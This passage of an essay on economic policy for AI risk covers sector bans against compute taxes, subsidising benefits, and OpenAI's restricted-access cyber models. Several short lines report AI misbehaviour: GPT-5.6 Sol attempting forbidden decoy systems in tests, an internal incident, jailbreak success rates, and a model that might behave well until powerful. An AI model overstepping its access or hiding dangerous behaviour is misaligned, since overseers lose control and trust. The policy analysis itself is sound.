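Companies switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a tax could correct this exactly if each sector had its own rate, but that a single rate generally cannot. Suppose a social media platform and a hospital would each gain 10 from an AI system. The platform's use would cause 50 in expected harm, of which the platform would bear 1. The hospital's use would cause 4, of which the hospital would bear 3. Society would be better off if only the hospital used the system. But stopping the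 platform takes a tax of 9, and a tax of 7 is enough to stop the hospital, so any single rate that stops the platform also stops the hospital.

A carbon tax can use a single rate because every tonne emitted does the same harm. The harm from an AI model depends on what customers do with it, but a tax on training compute charges the developer the same amount however they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single tax rate can get the timing of AI adoption right in every sector only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also suffer the most themselves.

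Their alternative is to ban the new technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and let companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. In the model, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation, as long as companies in every sector bear less than the full damage. Combining a ban with a tax is better still. Regulators would need only a rough idea of which sectors are riskiest. The EU's AI law already singles out risky uses, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

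A ban by sector helps when the harm depends on where people use the technology. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society survives the disaster and that it learns about the technology at the same speed whether or not anybody uses it. If people discover harms only through use, a trial in a few sectors makes more sense than waiting, but they leave that case for later work. A year without incidents is also poor evidence of safety if a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful.

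### Paying for the benefits separately

All these charges make a developer pay for harm to strangers but give it nothing for benefits to strangers, such as new medicines or cheaper software. Weil accepts that AI may bring such benefits, but he does not think they excuse developers from paying for the risks they create. He thinks governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, while the courts make developers bear the risk in full.

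Suppose a model would earn its developer $3 billion, bring other people $5 billion of benefits and do them $4 billion of expected harm. If the developer has to pay for the harm and gets nothing for the benefits to others, it will not build the model, although the world would be $4 billion better off with it. The developer will build it if the government either excuses it from paying for the harm, or charges it for the harm and pays it a $5 billion subsidy for the benefits. But suppose the developer could also reduce the expected harm to $1 billion by spending $1 billion on safety. It has a reason to do this only if it has to pay for the harm, because the spending then saves it $3 billion. The world ends up $6 billion better off instead of $4 billion.

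Weil would excuse the risk only if the benefit lost by charging for it outweighed the danger removed, and if governments had no better way to reward the benefit. He thinks they have one in subsidies, on which Congress already spends billions. Rewarding benefits is also easier than charging for risks, because a government can, for example, wait until a new drug works before awarding a prize. A grant for a general-purpose model would be worse, since it would also pay for the model's dangerous abilities.

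### Restricted access as a cleaner process

People who think the comparison with carbon still works can argue that safety work, limits on access and restrictions on use are AI's equivalent of clean energy, and that they would help even if they removed only part of the harm. Suppose the factory owner could halve the harm from each unit, from 40 to 20, by spending 10 more per unit. With a tax equal to the remaining harm, she would do so and make 70 units, for a net gain of 2,450 to her and her neighbours together. That is more than the 1,800 they had with no cleaner process, but less than the 4,050 they had with a perfectly clean one. If the tax stayed at 40 however she made the units, she would not spend the extra 10. A flat tax on compute would likewise fail to reward developers for making AI safer.

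OpenAI tried a partial remedy of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Other customers could still use Astra for ordinary programming. OpenAI then planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

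In November OpenAI offered a more specialised model to a limited number of vetted customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a system trained to find flaws and develop fixes within limits that researchers set. As a preview, OpenAI said it had found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and written working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The software's owners have patched them all, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. The same ability would have been very useful to criminals, and restricting who could use it preserved a good part of the benefit.

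The restrictions don't stop every prohibited request, however. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI might notice and close the account. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work.

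Limits on customers don't stop systems from misbehaving inside the company, as happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI responded to that separately by isolating its models and monitoring them more closely. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter forbidden decoy systems 56% of the time, while Astra kept to its task. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It still released Astra, so the cost was bearable for a company of its size.

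A greater weakness is that hackers refused by OpenAI can look for another model. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Restricting access therefore mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and it does harm if it slows defenders more than attackers.

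OpenAI adopted its restrictions without a tax, but it had a commercial reason to. According to Fortune, it regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. A rival without that business might have less reason to adopt similar restrictions. A charge that decreased as the remaining danger decreased, such as a risk-weighted permit, would give the rival a financial reason to do so.

### Fossil fuels were useful too

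Hinton's contrast makes the carbon problem look easier than it was. Coal and oil also brought enormous benefits. Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and fossil fuels powered most of that growth. In 1975, when solar panels were far too expensive to replace coal, a heavy carbon tax would mostly have made people use less energy. Airlines and cement makers still lack a cheap substitute. On this view, AI safety in 2026 is roughly where solar power was in 1975, and it makes sense to fund safety research.

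Some dangers from AI might be removed the way solar power removes smoke from electricity generation, without losing what the buyer wanted. Nobody who buys an AI system wants it to escape human control, so better training methods might one day remove that danger and leave the system as useful as before. Hacking is different because defenders and attackers want the same skill. Better training can make a system refuse more of the people who would misuse that skill, but someone still has to decide who those people are.
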